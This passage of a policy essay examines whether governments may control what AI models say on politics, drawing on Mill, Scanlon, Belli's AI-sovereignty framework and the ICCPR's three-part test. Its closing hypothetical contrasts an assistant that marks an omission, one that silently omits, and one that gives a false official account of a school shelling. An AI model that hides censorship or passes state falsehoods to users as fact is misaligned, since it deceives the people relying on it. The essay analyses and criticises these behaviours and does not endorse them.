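A state that controls an assistant's answers differs from the judge in the jury example. The judge is not on trial, and lawyers for both sides know what the judge excluded and can appeal. A government that decides what assistants may say about its own war or its own leader is a party to the case, and users don't see what it removed. John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion still works here because it doesn't require people to be very rational. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, it requires only that open discussion work better than an arbiter who suppresses whatever he thinks false.

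Milder remedies include AI literacy teaching and warnings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching helps. The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, some participants saw a card before the chat disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions, and disclosure of persuasive intent reduced persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

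The two results may be compatible. The policy questions had no correct answer, whereas the conversations about conspiracies depended on evidence and were much less persuasive when the researchers made the AI argue without any. A defender of autonomy would want a warning that makes people more careful about one-sided advocacy without making them ignore good evidence.

### A people and its government

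Almost everyone accepts that a people may govern some of the influences on its shared life. Elected parliaments set school curricula, fund public broadcasters and protect minority languages. Scanlon counts shaping a shared culture among the interests that free expression serves.

But he means each citizen's interest in taking part in a common culture. He argues that a state that bans the film *Brokeback Mountain* for showing homosexuality in a favourable light does wrong partly because it denies people their share in deciding how their society's customs will change. A ministry that fixes what assistants may say about homosexuality denies them the same share. In this case, the interest in a common culture is a reason against national control, although it was supposed to support it.

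An elected government can reply that it speaks for the people. This is a reasonable defense of a tax or a road, because voters who dislike the result can remove the government. It is a weaker defense of control over political answers, which affects the information voters use to decide whether to remove the government. John Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that restricting free political speech "always implies at least a partial suspension of democracy". A government that doesn't hold free elections has an even weaker claim to speak for the people. Opinion polls can't make up for this, because approval that people form under censorship is poor evidence that they would have accepted the censorship.

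The best counter-reply is that foreign companies have even less claim to speak for anyone. Citizens can vote out a minister, but not the chief executive of OpenAI. This is a good reason for democracies to regulate such companies, for example by requiring them to disclose slants, avoid covert persuasion and leave room for competitors. Such rules leave voters' sources of information intact, so voters can still revise them at the next election. Users can also stop using a company's assistant more easily than citizens can leave a state.

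### Sovereignty as capacity

A country can reduce its dependence on foreign AI without controlling what assistants say. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. His framework covers eight layers: data, models and other software, computing power, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and AI safety. Most countries cannot become fully independent in all eight, so he proposes that they aim for influence without full control.

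A country that follows this advice might train engineers, build an archive of texts in its own languages and require systems to be compatible with those of other suppliers. If a foreign company then withdrew or began to slant its answers, officials could detect the change and switch to another system. That would address the reasonable part of the argument for national control, the fear of depending on one supplier, and users would have more assistants to choose from.

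The first objection is that building capacity takes years and a lot of money, and a poor country with a small language will go on using foreign defaults in the meantime. Disclosure rules would help it sooner than a national model. The second, more troubling objection is that a government that can build a model can also censor one. Belli's definition includes control over AI systems as well as understanding them. Just Security therefore asks governments to assess how their AI projects affect human rights and to let the affected communities comment. An assessment by the ministry that ordered the model would be worth little, so independent scrutiny matters most.

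### The human rights test

International law offers a more exact way to judge a restriction. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights treats opinion and expression differently. Everyone may hold opinions without interference, and the article allows no exceptions. Freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to seek and receive information across borders, may have limits, but each limit has to meet three conditions:

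- **Lawful.** A law must provide for it, in terms clear enough for people to follow.
- **For a listed aim.** The aims are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
- **Necessary.** The limit must actually serve the aim, and no milder measure would do.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not list protecting people from foreign ideas among the permitted grounds for restricting expression. A government could try to justify such a restriction on grounds of security or morals, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, has said that limits based on morals must not derive from a single tradition. It has also said that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism. The covenant binds states, not companies, and China has signed but never ratified it. Its test is still useful as a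 moral standard because it requires a government to justify each restriction rather than its right to rule.

### One legal limit, three answers

In a hypothetical country at war, parliament bans anyone from publishing an army unit's location until 30 days after the unit has moved. Shells then hit a school in a border village. A resident asks an assistant what happened and whether soldiers had been nearby, which affects who is to blame. According to reliable reports, a unit had camped next to the school. The assistant could apply the ban in three ways.

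| Method | The assistant's answer |
|---|---|
| Marked omission | Shells hit the school and killed eleven people. A wartime law bars me from saying whether or where soldiers were in the area. |
| Silent omission | Shells hit the school and killed eleven people. Each side blames the other. |
| Substituted official account | Shells hit the school and killed eleven people. There were no soldiers in the area, and the enemy aimed at the children. |

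The ban itself has a good chance of surviving court review because it is clear, serves national security, and ends after a fixed time. A court might still find 30 days too long.

Under the marked omission, the resident loses one fact but knows what kind of fact is missing. The words "whether or where" matter because a notice that appeared only when soldiers had been present would reveal their presence, so the assistant has to show it for every question of this kind. Marking an omission doesn't make a bad law acceptable, however. If parliament had banned reports of the deaths to spare the defence minister embarrassment, the ban would still be a violation even if a notice disclosed it.

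The silent omission withholds the same fact and also hides that the law restricted the answer. It makes the soldiers no safer than the notice does, so the extra secrecy fails the test of necessity. The government might say that notices lower morale, but it would have to show that the danger was real and that no milder measure would address it. A general dislike of visible censorship wouldn't be enough. Residents who don't know about the omission also have no reason to challenge it in court.

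The substituted account fails at an earlier step, because a law against publishing the army's position doesn't authorise anyone to publish a false one. Even if parliament passed a second law requiring the ministry's version, the substitution would be unnecessary, since leaving the position out would protect the soldiers equally well. The ministry can still give its account under its own name, and the assistant can report it as the ministry's.

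Substitution may also violate the freedom of opinion. The covenant clearly forbids forcing people to hold a view, but it is less settled how far it forbids deceiving them into one. A government that argues openly is not interfering with opinion, since otherwise every ministerial speech would break the covenant. A government comes much closer to interference when it plants a false account in a source people trust and they can't recognise the account as the state's. If that does count as interference with opinion, the safety of the soldiers can't justify it, because the freedom of opinion has no exceptions.
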